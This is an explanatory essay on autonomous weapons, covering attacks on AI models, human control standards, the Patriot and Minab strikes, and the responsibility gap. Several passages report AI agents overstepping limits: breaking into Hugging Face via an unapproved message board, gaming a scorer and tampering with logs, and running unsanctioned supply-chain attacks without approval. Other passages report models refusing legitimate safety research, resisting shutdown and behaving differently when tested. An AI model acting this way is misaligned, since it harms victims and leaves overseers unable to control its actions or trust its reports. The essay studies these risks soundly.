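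The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position as often as they liked. An enemy who copies the software from a captured drone gains the same access. Without that access, an attack is harder but still possible, since the ring trick also worked on Go programs that the attacker had never played.

More recent results are mixed. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested programs trained by self-play on small games, many of them forms of poker. The programs played badly when an attacker blocked carefully chosen moves, and further training did not restore their play. In one family of games, blocking chosen moves was 2.2 times as effective as blocking moves at random in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as effective in one with 5,531.

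*GPT-Red* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Language models trained against an attacker that kept changing its methods became steadily more resistant to instructions planted in the material they read, including in tests not used in training. Toy poker and text are both far from recognising trucks, but this result is a good reason not to assume that defence is hopeless.

### Deceiving a model that drives a robot

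An older robot works from sensor readings and a fixed set of commands. A robot run by a vision-language-action model may also take in free-form instructions, stored memories and messages from other robots. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker may be able to compromise such a robot by manipulating information the model relies on, without breaking into the motor controller.

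Greater capability opens these extra routes of attack. Li and colleagues compare a face-recognition door lock, which an attacker can deceive only through what its sensors pick up, with a museum guide robot, which an attacker can also mislead through conversation. If a robot has memory and tools, an attacker can exploit those too.

Liu and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences up to August 2026. They cite a finding that a model's verbal refusals do not reliably match what the robot then does, so a test that checks only the model's replies can miss a dangerous movement. Researchers have focused on attacks on perception and movement commands, and much less on memory, networks and trust between robots, all of which a swarm would depend on. Liu and colleagues warn that the number of papers about a weakness doesn't measure how likely anyone is to exploit it.

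Simple weapons can be fooled too. Pilots have used flares against heat-seeking missiles for decades. But engineers can list most of the ways to fool a heat seeker, and nobody can do this for a network that takes in both pictures and language.

A weapon that misses because of a decoy is mainly a problem for the army that fired it. But if a deception makes a bus look like a rocket launcher, the passengers die, and an enemy might arrange this on purpose to discredit that army.

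### Recognising a tank and recognising a surrender

KataGo became superhuman partly because every game of Go ends with a result, which showed during training whether the moves had worked. Lap times serve the same purpose in racing. Tank recognition also has a clear right answer, because an object either is a tank or is not.

Proportionality judgments can't be checked against agreed correct answers, because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit and experienced lawyers disagree about real cases. Developers could train a model to match the majority view of a panel of military lawyers, which might make it more consistent than a tired officer. But without an agreed standard, they couldn't show that its judgments were better than those of the best people.

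Questions about surrender have right answers, but those answers depend on the situation. In May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to live. Its operators dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and it led him to Ukrainian lines. A network trained to find soldiers would have detected him, but to accept his surrender, software would also have had to interpret his gestures, assess whether they were a trick, and do something other than attack. Arkin lists recognizing people who are out of the fight among the unsolved problems. Object recognition has improved enormously since he wrote, but identifying a soldier more accurately does not establish whether he is still fighting.

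Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, describe a weapon patrolling a tense border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. It could make this mistake even if its sensors located every shot correctly. They also note that repeatedly tuning a model for one place can make it worse in others that its original training covered.

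Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, discusses such judgements in an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. A commander can tell soldiers that they may defend themselves but must not start a war, and they will work out what this means as events unfold. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed the false missile alarm in 1983, considered things that were not in the satellite's data. He knew that the warning system was new, thought that an attack with only five missiles made no sense, and called the radar stations, which had detected nothing.

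Scharre's interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, replies that language models have much of this background knowledge and that developers can train them to be cautious. She is right about frontier models, which can give reasons like Petrov's when asked. But his story is so well known that a model's ability to repeat it is weak evidence of how it would handle a crisis nobody has written about. The small network on a drone has no such background knowledge. Models with enough of it to attempt these judgements can also make long plans, and those plans don't always match what their users intended.

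### Winning without doing the job

Suppose developers train a drone swarm's planning software to destroy as many enemy trucks per drone as possible, and they count a destroyed truck as an enemy truck if the drone's own classifier labeled it military. Destroying a farm truck that the classifier mislabeled then counts as a success. Farm trucks are also easier to hit than military trucks because nobody hides them, so better planning software would find and attack more of the mislabeled ones.

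*Misalignment* is an AI system's pursuit of something other than what its designers or users intended. A gap between the goal people had in mind and the one they wrote down is enough to cause it, even without malice or consciousness. *CheatBench* (2026) tests for misalignment in *agents*, models that use software tools to carry out many steps on their own. In one task, an agent has to win a chess or Go game from a favourable position, but it can edit the game's files, so it could change the board to win without playing well.

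The most serious known case happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated on an unapproved message board and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact the report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text.

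About 1,200 agents used the board. Greenblatt writes in his summary that they took less than four hours to develop a cheat that worked across the tasks. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* cites the report's figures of more than 70,000 messages, 700 agents that took part in the attack, and faked content in 7 per cent of the transcripts examined. The agents were apparently trying to find out how the scorer worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

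Newer models do not necessarily follow orders better. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned *supply-chain attacks* in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. These attacks tamper with software that the victims will later install.

Astra sometimes asked for permission and then continued without human approval, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software-security company Socket. In a separate test by the institute, the instructions named several systems as off limits. OpenAI says reviewers identified 19 incidents in that test, of which two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cyber safeguards the institute had switched off, and the rest involved another laboratory's models.

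Almost none of this applies to the truck detector on a small drone, which cannot send messages or devise a way around its limits. The drone-boat accidents and the Zaporizhzhia strike did not involve such behavior either.

The evidence applies more directly to systems like Scout AI's, in which a large model breaks an order into tasks for armed vehicles, and to agents at headquarters. In these systems, a written instruction to leave a village alone is a weak safeguard if the model can reach its goal faster by ignoring it. Investigators also cannot rely on a log that the model can alter. Designers can enforce the limits with separate hardware and store the log where the model cannot write to it.

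How often the software agents misbehaved is weak evidence of how often weapons would. The agents had hacking tools, long tasks, many possible attempts and, in the Hugging Face case, a reason to cheat the scorer, whereas an armed drone usually has one flight and one warhead. In a few laboratory experiments, language models controlling robots have also acted to prevent people from switching them off, but the set-ups were too artificial to estimate how often this would happen in use.

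### When a model can recognise a test

Tests predict how a weapon will behave only if it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In 2015, regulators exposed software in Volkswagen's diesel cars that detected the conditions of an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Engineers wrote that behaviour deliberately, but a language model can learn something similar if its training rewards good behaviour in situations that look like tests.

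Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of its tests as tests and always behaves well when it does. If it completes 30,000 tests without a wrongful attack, only the 3,000 it failed to recognise are evidence of how it will behave in use. By the rule of three, those 3,000 support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, not the 1 in 10,000 that testers would expect to claim from all 30,000. If the model recognised every test, the results would provide no evidence of how it behaves when unwatched. Testers usually don't know what share it recognised.

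Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a laboratory for the safety of physical AI, expect advanced robots to recognise when they are in a simulator and behave differently there. Simulated images and forces differ from real ones in many small ways, and a capable model could learn to detect these differences. They have not yet tested this prediction. If they are right, simulation, the cheapest kind of test, would become less useful as models became more capable. A conventional detector may also perform differently in a simulator, but it does not plan its behaviour around being in one.

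Flights on a real range with an inert warhead would give the model fewer clues that it is being tested, since its camera and motion sensors would pick up real scenery and wind. Realistic tests also seem possible in software. Nexairi, a technology site, reports that UK AISI built coding scenarios that several models could not reliably distinguish from real use. Those models are now about a year old, and more capable ones may be harder to fool.

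### A weapon that refuses an order

Arkin wants robots to be able to refuse plainly unlawful orders, as soldiers have a duty to do. A robot that checked each order against the law of war could do this without fearing its commander, though Arkin concedes that armies may be reluctant to give machines this right. Wijk and colleagues record that in the Hugging Face attack, one agent called another's actions malicious and decided not to take part, but the attack went ahead with about 700 others.

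A refusal can also kill the people who depend on the weapon. If a ship's defence gun holds fire because an incoming missile resembles an airliner, the crew has only a few seconds left, which is too little time to overrule it. Models sometimes refuse legitimate work. According to Nexairi, UK AISI found that two Claude models frequently declined to help with AI safety research. An enemy who learned what triggers a refusal could exploit it, for example by painting red crosses on ammunition trucks, which is illegal but has happened in war. The court dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is partly about whether a developer may build refusals into a model it sells to an army.

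The harm from wrongly holding fire depends on the weapon. A drone hunting for trucks would miss an opportunity and may be lost, so its designers can make holding fire the default. A gun protecting a crew needs a default that favours firing, so it is safe to use only where there are no airliners or friendly aircraft.

The timing of a refusal also matters. When a model at headquarters declines to plan an attack, officers can review its reasons and plan the attack themselves if they disagree. Nobody can do this when a drone refuses after losing its link. Crews can prepare for a fixed rule, such as no attack within 200 metres of a listed hospital, because they know before take-off where it applies, but a language model's refusals may depend on how somebody phrased the order.

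Arkin counts soldiers' unwillingness to kill among their failings, citing a claim, which historians doubt, that only 15 per cent of American troops in a Second World War study had fired at enemy positions. But such unwillingness can also help stop a massacre. A machine lacks pity as well as anger, so if its commanders order it to fire on a crowd, the outcome depends on its programming, which the same commanders may control.

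### Which risks fall and which rise

Better flying and recognition should reduce collisions, misses and mistaken identifications in conditions like those the AI was trained in. These failures are common, so the gain could be large. Fear and fatigue don't affect the machine's part of the decision, but that was already true of older automated weapons such as the Phalanx gun.

By contrast, a general-purpose model that follows spoken orders, remembers earlier missions and makes plans gives an enemy more ways to mislead it and is better able to find ways around its instructions. It may also be harder to test. Evidence as of 2026 suggests that these risks rise with capability unless developers work on them separately. *GPT-Red* describes developers doing so with some success. The model's judgement may improve, but there is no accepted way to measure how well it judges proportionality.

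Commanders can also cancel out a gain in accuracy by trusting the weapon in places with more civilians. If a detector makes a tenth as many false identifications per civilian vehicle, but they use it in a city with fifty times as many civilian vehicles, it will make five times as many in total. Arkin's own proposal avoids this by limiting such weapons to narrow situations, alongside soldiers. In those situations, a highly skilled but narrow system could plausibly save lives, and a model that can also hold a conversation would be little more useful.

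## Can people control a weapon that acts faster than they do?

Arkin's proposal to use narrow weapons alongside soldiers assumes that the soldiers can step in when a machine is about to make a mistake. Whether they can depends on how many seconds they have, what information reaches them and whether they doubt the machine when they should. Governments broadly agree that people must keep some control over weapons, but the same drone can meet one of the main standards for that control and fail another.

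### Four standards and one drone

Suppose a commander sends a drone with one warhead to search a square of farmland five kilometres on each side. For half an hour, the drone is allowed to attack the first self-propelled howitzer (a large gun mounted on a tracked vehicle) it recognises. A village lies in one corner. Jamming cuts the radio link soon after launch, so nobody can watch the video or call the drone back.

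Campaigners prefer the phrase *meaningful human control*. The group Article 36 brought it into the debate in 2013, and the ICRC's November statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), also uses it. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that without such control nobody can be meaningfully accountable for what a weapon does.

The phrase has no agreed definition. Some supporters want a person to approve every strike, which would rule this drone out. The ICRC would permit some weapons that choose their own targets. In a working paper for the Geneva talks, the ICRC (2026) asks states to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature. Such a weapon could attack a howitzer but not a pickup truck, even one driven by soldiers. Since 2021 the ICRC has also recommended that armies use these weapons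 only under effective supervision and where there are no civilians, so the lost link and the village would both count against the mission.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes two conditions for meaningful human control. The *tracking* condition requires a weapon to respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a drone's commander would hold fire because a school bus had stopped beside the target howitzer, the drone must hold fire too. The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the weapon understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

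Neither condition requires a person to approve each strike. A fast weapon could meet both in an empty stretch of sea, where there is little for it to overlook, and a slow one could fail because the officer approving its targets doesn't understand how it finds them. The drone over the farmland fails the tracking condition if it recognises howitzers but not buses, unless the commander has good reason to expect no buses. No weapon or soldier responds to every reason a thoughtful person would consider, and the two philosophers set no threshold, so somebody still has to decide how much responsiveness is enough.

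The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States argued that "appropriate" has to be flexible because no single level suits every weapon and situation. Under this standard, the commander could launch the drone after choosing the square, the half-hour and the type of target, if it had passed the required reviews. The standard would not by itself prevent a search for pickup trucks, though the law of war might. NDTV notes that the standard falls far short of what campaigners want.

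The UN wording falls between these positions. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the government experts who meet under the UN weapons convention, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It lists measures states should take, including limits on a weapon's targets and on where and how long it operates. Under this draft, the drone could fly if it had a timer to disarm it, because self-deactivation can replace a recall signal. It is less clear whether the drone could target pickup trucks, because the draft restricts such weapons to "military objects", which could mean only things like howitzers or could include any truck that soldiers are using.

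| Standard | Howitzers, link lost | Pickup trucks, link lost |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control, read as approval of each strike | No | No |
| Meaningful human control, as the ICRC would apply it | Not with a village in the area and no supervision | No |
| Tracking and tracing | Only if the drone is unlikely to miss a reason to hold fire | Rarely, since so much depends on who is in the truck |
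| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Yes, after review and testing | Yes, if the commander can use it lawfully |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Yes, with advance limits and a timer | Unclear |

By September 2026 the experts had changed the UN phrase to "control and human judgment". That month Human Rights Watch asked them to apply the word "human" to both nouns, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Turkey said the phrase does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript. Russia wants each state to choose its own form of control, according to another transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. States could therefore accept the same words and still disagree about what control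 a drone requires.

### Twelve and a half seconds

Requiring a person to approve each shot is hardest in defence. An attack drone flying at 40 metres a second covers 500 metres in 12.5 seconds. If the crew of a gun first detects it at that distance, they have 12.5 seconds to identify it, decide and shoot it down. If 20 drones arrive together and one supervisor has to judge them all, the time for each is:

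12.5 ÷ 20 ≈ 0.6 seconds

Most people need about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on. With 0.6 seconds per drone, a supervisor could press a button for each one but could not check whether it was friendly. The supervisor would actually have less than 0.6 seconds per drone, because the gun needs part of the 12.5 seconds to aim and fire.

The number of targets that one person can examine is:

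number = distance ÷ (speed × seconds per decision)

At three seconds per decision, the supervisor can review four drones. The gun's default setting determines what happens to the other 16. If the gun fires only with approval, all 16 get through. If it fires unless somebody objects, it shoots at all 16, including any that belong to its own side. The supervisor can't control either outcome once the drones appear. The most important human decision in the engagement is the choice of default, which somebody made beforehand.

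The crew can also gain time. If a better radar detects the 20 drones at two kilometres, the supervisor has 50 seconds, or 2.5 seconds per drone. With the original radar, five supervisors could examine all the drones if they divided them up without confusion. Or the commander could keep friendly aircraft out of the area and decide in advance that anything approaching fast from one direction is hostile. Crews of automatic ship-defence guns have long relied on such decisions, though Scharre says in his interview with 80,000 Hours that countries have not widely used the automatic modes of their air defences in war.

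An attacker is usually under less time pressure than a defender. Buildings don't move, and a drone looking for howitzers can often circle while someone checks the picture, if its communications link works. Commanders mostly choose the pace of an attack, though competition may influence their choice. Scharre quotes Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. Scharre finds a speed limit on warfare appealing but does not know how anyone would enforce it.

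### The Patriot crews of 2003

Even when people have time to question a machine, they may not do so. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in 1999 with a simulated flying task. Some participants had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. They were more likely than participants without an aid to miss events that the aid did not flag (errors of omission). They also followed wrong advice from the aid when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it (errors of commission).

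The best-known military case is the Patriot, the American air-defence system that shot down a British Tornado in 2003, killing both airmen. Its computer classifies each object on the radar by features such as speed, height and flight path. The crew can fire on the computer's recommendation or set the system to fire automatically.

On 23 March, early in the invasion of Iraq, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A nearby Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The battery's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the battery's crew believed it was coming for them. Their equipment sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

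The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, identified several causes. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad and covered many types besides those Iraq might have. The crew had trained to recognise general threats but not to spot false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a wider picture of the air traffic. The Tornado's own identification equipment had probably failed. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its course changed.

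A day or so later, another battery's radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the radar. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the system falsely reported a ballistic missile. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes the sequence. After the earlier accident, crews kept their launchers on standby as a precaution. When the false missile appeared, a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready, although nobody had ordered it to.

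In a 2005 summary of its findings, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, said that the Patriot missile system's procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. This would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in the first month of the Iraq war Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the computer had mistaken one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would have reported about as many false missiles as real ones. The board also found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly, and it recommended giving operators more control.

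A person made the decision to fire when the Patriot crew shot down the Tornado. The crew had a minute to decide, about a hundred times as long as the supervisor with 20 drones has for each decision. A minute was too short because the crew had no second source of information and no training in when to doubt the one they had.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards naval compound.

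The Pentagon has investigated but not published its findings. The fullest account is a Bloomberg story, republished by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), in which officials involved in the investigation anonymously described a series of preventable failures. By 2017, new walls and entrances separated the school from the base, and a 2018 satellite image shows a soccer pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility.

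That outdated entry went into the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data for commanders. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) describes how Maven classifies targets, recommends weapons and ranks targets with the help of Anthropic's Claude. The school was among the recommended targets for the first day. Work on target lists that once took staff hours took several minutes.

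The officials said some staff at Central Command, the headquarters that ran the attack, relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why the staff expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding errors in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Maven is a decision-support system, and neither it nor the Tomahawk was an autonomous weapon in this attack. People approved the target, and the missiles flew to it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that no available reporting shows AI independently deciding to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that people kept the final say over what to attack and when.

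Former military officials quoted by Military Times blame the strike on humans rather than AI, because people had failed to update the data. This is compatible with the investigators' account, in which some people left the record out of date and others assumed the software would catch such mistakes. In Skitka's terms this was an error of omission. Unlike the Patriot crew, who acted on a false alarm, the staff at Central Command seem to have taken the absence of an alarm as evidence that the target was valid.

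Several people would normally review such a target, including imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. If five reviewers each had an even chance of noticing the mistake, and each looked independently, they would catch it 97 per cent of the time:

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97

If all five reviewers read the same outdated record, they could be almost as likely to miss the error as a single reviewer. Someone who looked at a recent image or searched for the school's own website would have added a separate check.

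Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon teams that work to prevent civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the site. Such a review was routine but not compulsory, and it is unclear whether it would have raised doubts.

The officials behind this account could share only part of what they knew, and outsiders can't check how many staff relied on Maven or how much it affected the decision. In October 2026, Pentagon officials planned to hold the findings until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. It seems likely that reliance on Maven contributed, but the outdated entry and rushed planning might have been enough to cause the strike without it.

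More automation could also prevent some of these errors. The Los Angeles Times, citing a person familiar with the matter, reports that Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind each target and has already caught some anomalies. Targeting experts have suggested automatic comparisons with public sources such as Google Maps, which could flag any mismatch for a person to review. A check like this could well have found the school. But staff would also have more reason to assume that the software had looked for errors, so they might be even less likely to review the mistakes it missed.

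### Limits set before launch

People can also exercise control before the weapon is launched. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair of the UN talks asked delegates whether control might be indirect in some situations and come before the system selects a target. The experts' 2025 draft largely reflects this idea. It calls on states to limit the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks, and to make sure that a weapon can be switched off in time or can disarm or destroy itself.

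These limits work differently once the radio link fails:

| Limit | Works without a link? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Yes, if the drone knows its position | False satellite signals can shift the boundary |
| Duration | Yes, with an onboard timer | Civilians may arrive before the time is up |
| Type of target | Yes | It depends on correct recognition |
| Number of attacks | Yes for one drone, or with a fixed quota for each drone in a swarm | Drones out of contact cannot keep a shared count |
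| Self-deactivation | Yes | The device can fail and leave a live warhead |
| Abort by a person | No | An enemy can block the signal |

When most people hear that a human supervises a weapon, they imagine that the human can abort an attack. The power to abort is the only entry in the table that always needs a communications link. An army could preserve human control by programming its drones to break off whenever they lose contact for more than, say, ten seconds, but an enemy could then stop every drone with a jammer.

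A time limit can reduce risk a great deal without any improvement in the software. Suppose a drone is searching for military trucks on a road that carries 60 civilian vehicles an hour, and its classifier wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian vehicles. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false target is:

10 minutes: 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 per cent

60 minutes: 1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 70 per cent

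The shorter mission cuts this risk by about three-quarters. It also gives the drone less time to find a real target, so a commander might be tempted to extend it. The figures assume that traffic stays normal. If shelling starts in the next town and families flee along that road, the commander's estimate will be out of date, and with no link the drone will keep operating under the old limits.

Limits like these do little good if the weapon can change them. The 2025 draft asks states to ensure that a system cannot significantly alter its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. Turkey reads the later version as allowing functions such as navigation and self-protection within limits a person has already authorised. Letting a drone navigate for itself takes little control away from people if it stays inside its boundary. Self-protection is riskier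 because a drone allowed to shoot at whatever threatens it has a second type of target, and the commander may not have considered the consequences.

The draft would also have armies guard against automation bias and train operators in what a weapon can and cannot do. The Patriot findings support both measures. But training does not help an operator inspect a target once the link is lost, so the commander has to judge the situation before launch and set limits narrow enough for that judgement to hold until the mission ends. This may be easy on open water, but over a town the limits may have to be so narrow that the weapon is no longer useful.

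### AI that acts while people watch

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine that foresees AI initiating actions while people monitor them. It did not announce the approval, and the document is not public, but Bloomberg reviewed it. According to a new chapter, the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". In the example of the 20 drones, switching to monitoring would mean the gun shoots at the 16 drones the supervisor has no time to examine.

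The doctrine also warns the military against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. It says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems that need clear ethical guidelines, but it does not provide those guidelines. Commanders remain responsible for compliance with the law of war whatever tool they use.

Asked about the document, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. The Phalanx gun selects and strikes targets in automatic mode, but the official may not count it as AI because it follows handwritten rules. The statement describes current practice, so it does not rule out the systems the doctrine foresees. Being "in charge of every decision" could also mean anything from approving each strike to approving the whole operation.

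Supporters of this change are right that approving each attack can be impractical. A crew with 12.5 seconds to stop 20 incoming drones would probably die if its gun had to wait for 20 separate approvals, and those approvals would protect no civilians if none were nearby. Minab shows how easily people can extend this argument to cases where it is weak. The school had stood there for years, and the United States chose when to attack. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds, because the administration wanted an overwhelming first assault.

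In a comment to the news agency AFP, relayed by LB.ua, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations warns of control that is only formal, where an operator merely agrees to what an automated system proposes. The Tornado case comes close to this, since the Patriot crew did little more than accept the computer's mistake. A supporter of autonomy could conclude from her point that armies should drop such approvals and focus on limits set before launch. Her warning can equally support giving operators more time and better information so that they can judge a proposal before approving it.

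The choice between these depends partly on how often reviewers catch errors, which armies could measure. Airport security services add fake images of weapons to X-ray scans to test whether staff notice them. A headquarters could similarly put known mistakes, such as a former barracks that is now a clinic, in its practice target lists and count how many are approved at different review speeds. If reviewers catch most of them with ten minutes per target and almost none with one minute, the army would know how many targets its staff can approve in a day. The rate at which reviewers reject targets would be a poorer measure, because a low rate could mean either that the targets were sound or that the reviewers were inattentive.

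Keeping to such a limit would have a military disadvantage. Before the attack on Iran, planners were looking for strikes that would paralyse its forces before they could respond. With fewer targets on the first day, more Iranian missiles and boats might have survived to hit back. A commander can reasonably weigh that danger against the risk of bombing a school, but only before setting the pace of the strikes, because there is little left to decide once a reviewer has only a minute for each target.

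## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people?

When a reviewer has one minute per target, or a drone flies without a radio link, an attack may kill people whom nobody specifically decided to kill. Philosophers speak of a *responsibility gap* when an autonomous machine does harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Some conclude that armies should not use autonomous weapons at all. Courts have the narrower task of deciding who goes to prison and who pays compensation.

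### The argument in six steps

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. While a machine works as its manual describes, the operator controls it and is responsible for the results. If the machine was built with a flaw, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias thought this arrangement fails for machines that learn during use. He imagined a Mars vehicle that records how hard each kind of terrain was to cross and uses the record to steer. If it drives into a hole, it does so without the operator's command, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the decisive data came from Mars. Matthias did not propose a ban, because he thought society would not give up such machines.

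Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war. In his example, an aircraft run by AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A person who did this would face trial for a war crime. Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, sets out the general argument as numbered premises. Sparrow's version runs roughly like this:

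1. An army can fight justly only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes, above all those of civilians.
2. The programmers cannot answer for an autonomous weapon's choices, because they could neither predict nor control them.
3. The commander cannot, because the order to launch did not determine what the weapon attacked.
4. The machine cannot, because nobody can punish it.
5. There is no other candidate.
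6. So it is wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow's argument is about machines that act on something like their own beliefs and goals, not the weapons of his time, which he compared to long-range artillery. A drone that compares camera images with a list of objects, as the one in Zaporizhzhia apparently did, is closer to the artillery.

### Does somebody have to answer for every death?

Sparrow defends the opening premise by arguing that an army that kills people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin. He adds that relatives deserve to know who was responsible and why, and that courts can't prosecute war crimes if they can't identify the people behind them. He accepts that accidents happen in war, but he objects to weapons for which it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible, and he counts anti-personnel mines among them.

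Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that some deaths are nobody's fault, and that this can be acceptable even when a machine causes them. They compare such deaths to those caused by a bridge that collapses after rainfall expected only once in 300 years. If the engineers built it to a sensible standard and the inspectors did their job, the deaths are tragic but nobody is to blame. They imagine a standard for weapons that tolerates, say, one attack on a non-combatant for every 100 on combatants. If engineers built to that standard, officials enforced it and commanders stayed within the stated conditions of use, nobody would be to blame for the attack on the non-combatant.

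Such a standard must require that the weapon expose civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as the technology allows. Armies do not publish the error rates that would show whether a weapon meets the first requirement. This weakens the reply as a defence of today's weapons, but it also suggests that the blame would lie with officials who approve a weapon without such evidence, because they have failed in their duty.

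Even in wars fought by people, some deaths lead to no conviction. After the 2015 gunship attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the American military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted nobody, having concluded that they did not know the building was a hospital. If the opening premise required a culprit for every death, it would rule out crewed gunships too. Sparrow's more careful version depends heavily on how often an autonomous weapon leaves nobody to blame.

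### Programmers, commanders and people who accept the blame

Sparrow agrees that negligent programmers are to blame. He excuses the other programmers because they may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and because a system that learns may make choices they never encouraged. He compares them to parents, who aren't responsible for what their grown children do.

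The comparison doesn't fit a network whose parameters stay fixed after training. Its developers may be unable to say how it will label a particular truck, but they can measure how often it mislabels trucks of that kind, so they can answer for how thoroughly they tested the network and whether they reported the results honestly. Matthias's argument applies better to a weapon that keeps learning after launch.

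The strongest reply challenges the premise about the commander. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that an officer who sends a drone over a road controls the risk, even without controlling which vehicle it hits. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if, across all relevantly similar situations, it would occur whenever the commander gave the order and would not occur otherwise. By this test, the officer controls the exposure of everyone on the road to a risk of wrongful attack, but not the death of one particular driver.

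A commander may know that an autonomous weapon will probably misidentify a target if it spends an hour over a busy road. A commander who launches it anyway has decided to put the drivers there at risk, even without choosing which of them it might hit.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders do not fully control but are too young to bear full responsibility. Simpson and Müller think the comparison supports the opposite conclusion. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is clearly responsible for the killings they carried out. Giving a weapon to someone who is not competent to use it is itself wrong, and the same would be true of giving one to a machine that is not competent to use it.

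This reply has limits. Himmelreich applies it only to commanders who have a real choice not to deploy the weapon, which may leave out a lieutenant under orders. In his view, being responsible can also mean owing an explanation or an apology without deserving full blame. And a commander who launches after receiving a false risk estimate has a good excuse, so an inquiry would have to find whoever supplied the estimate.

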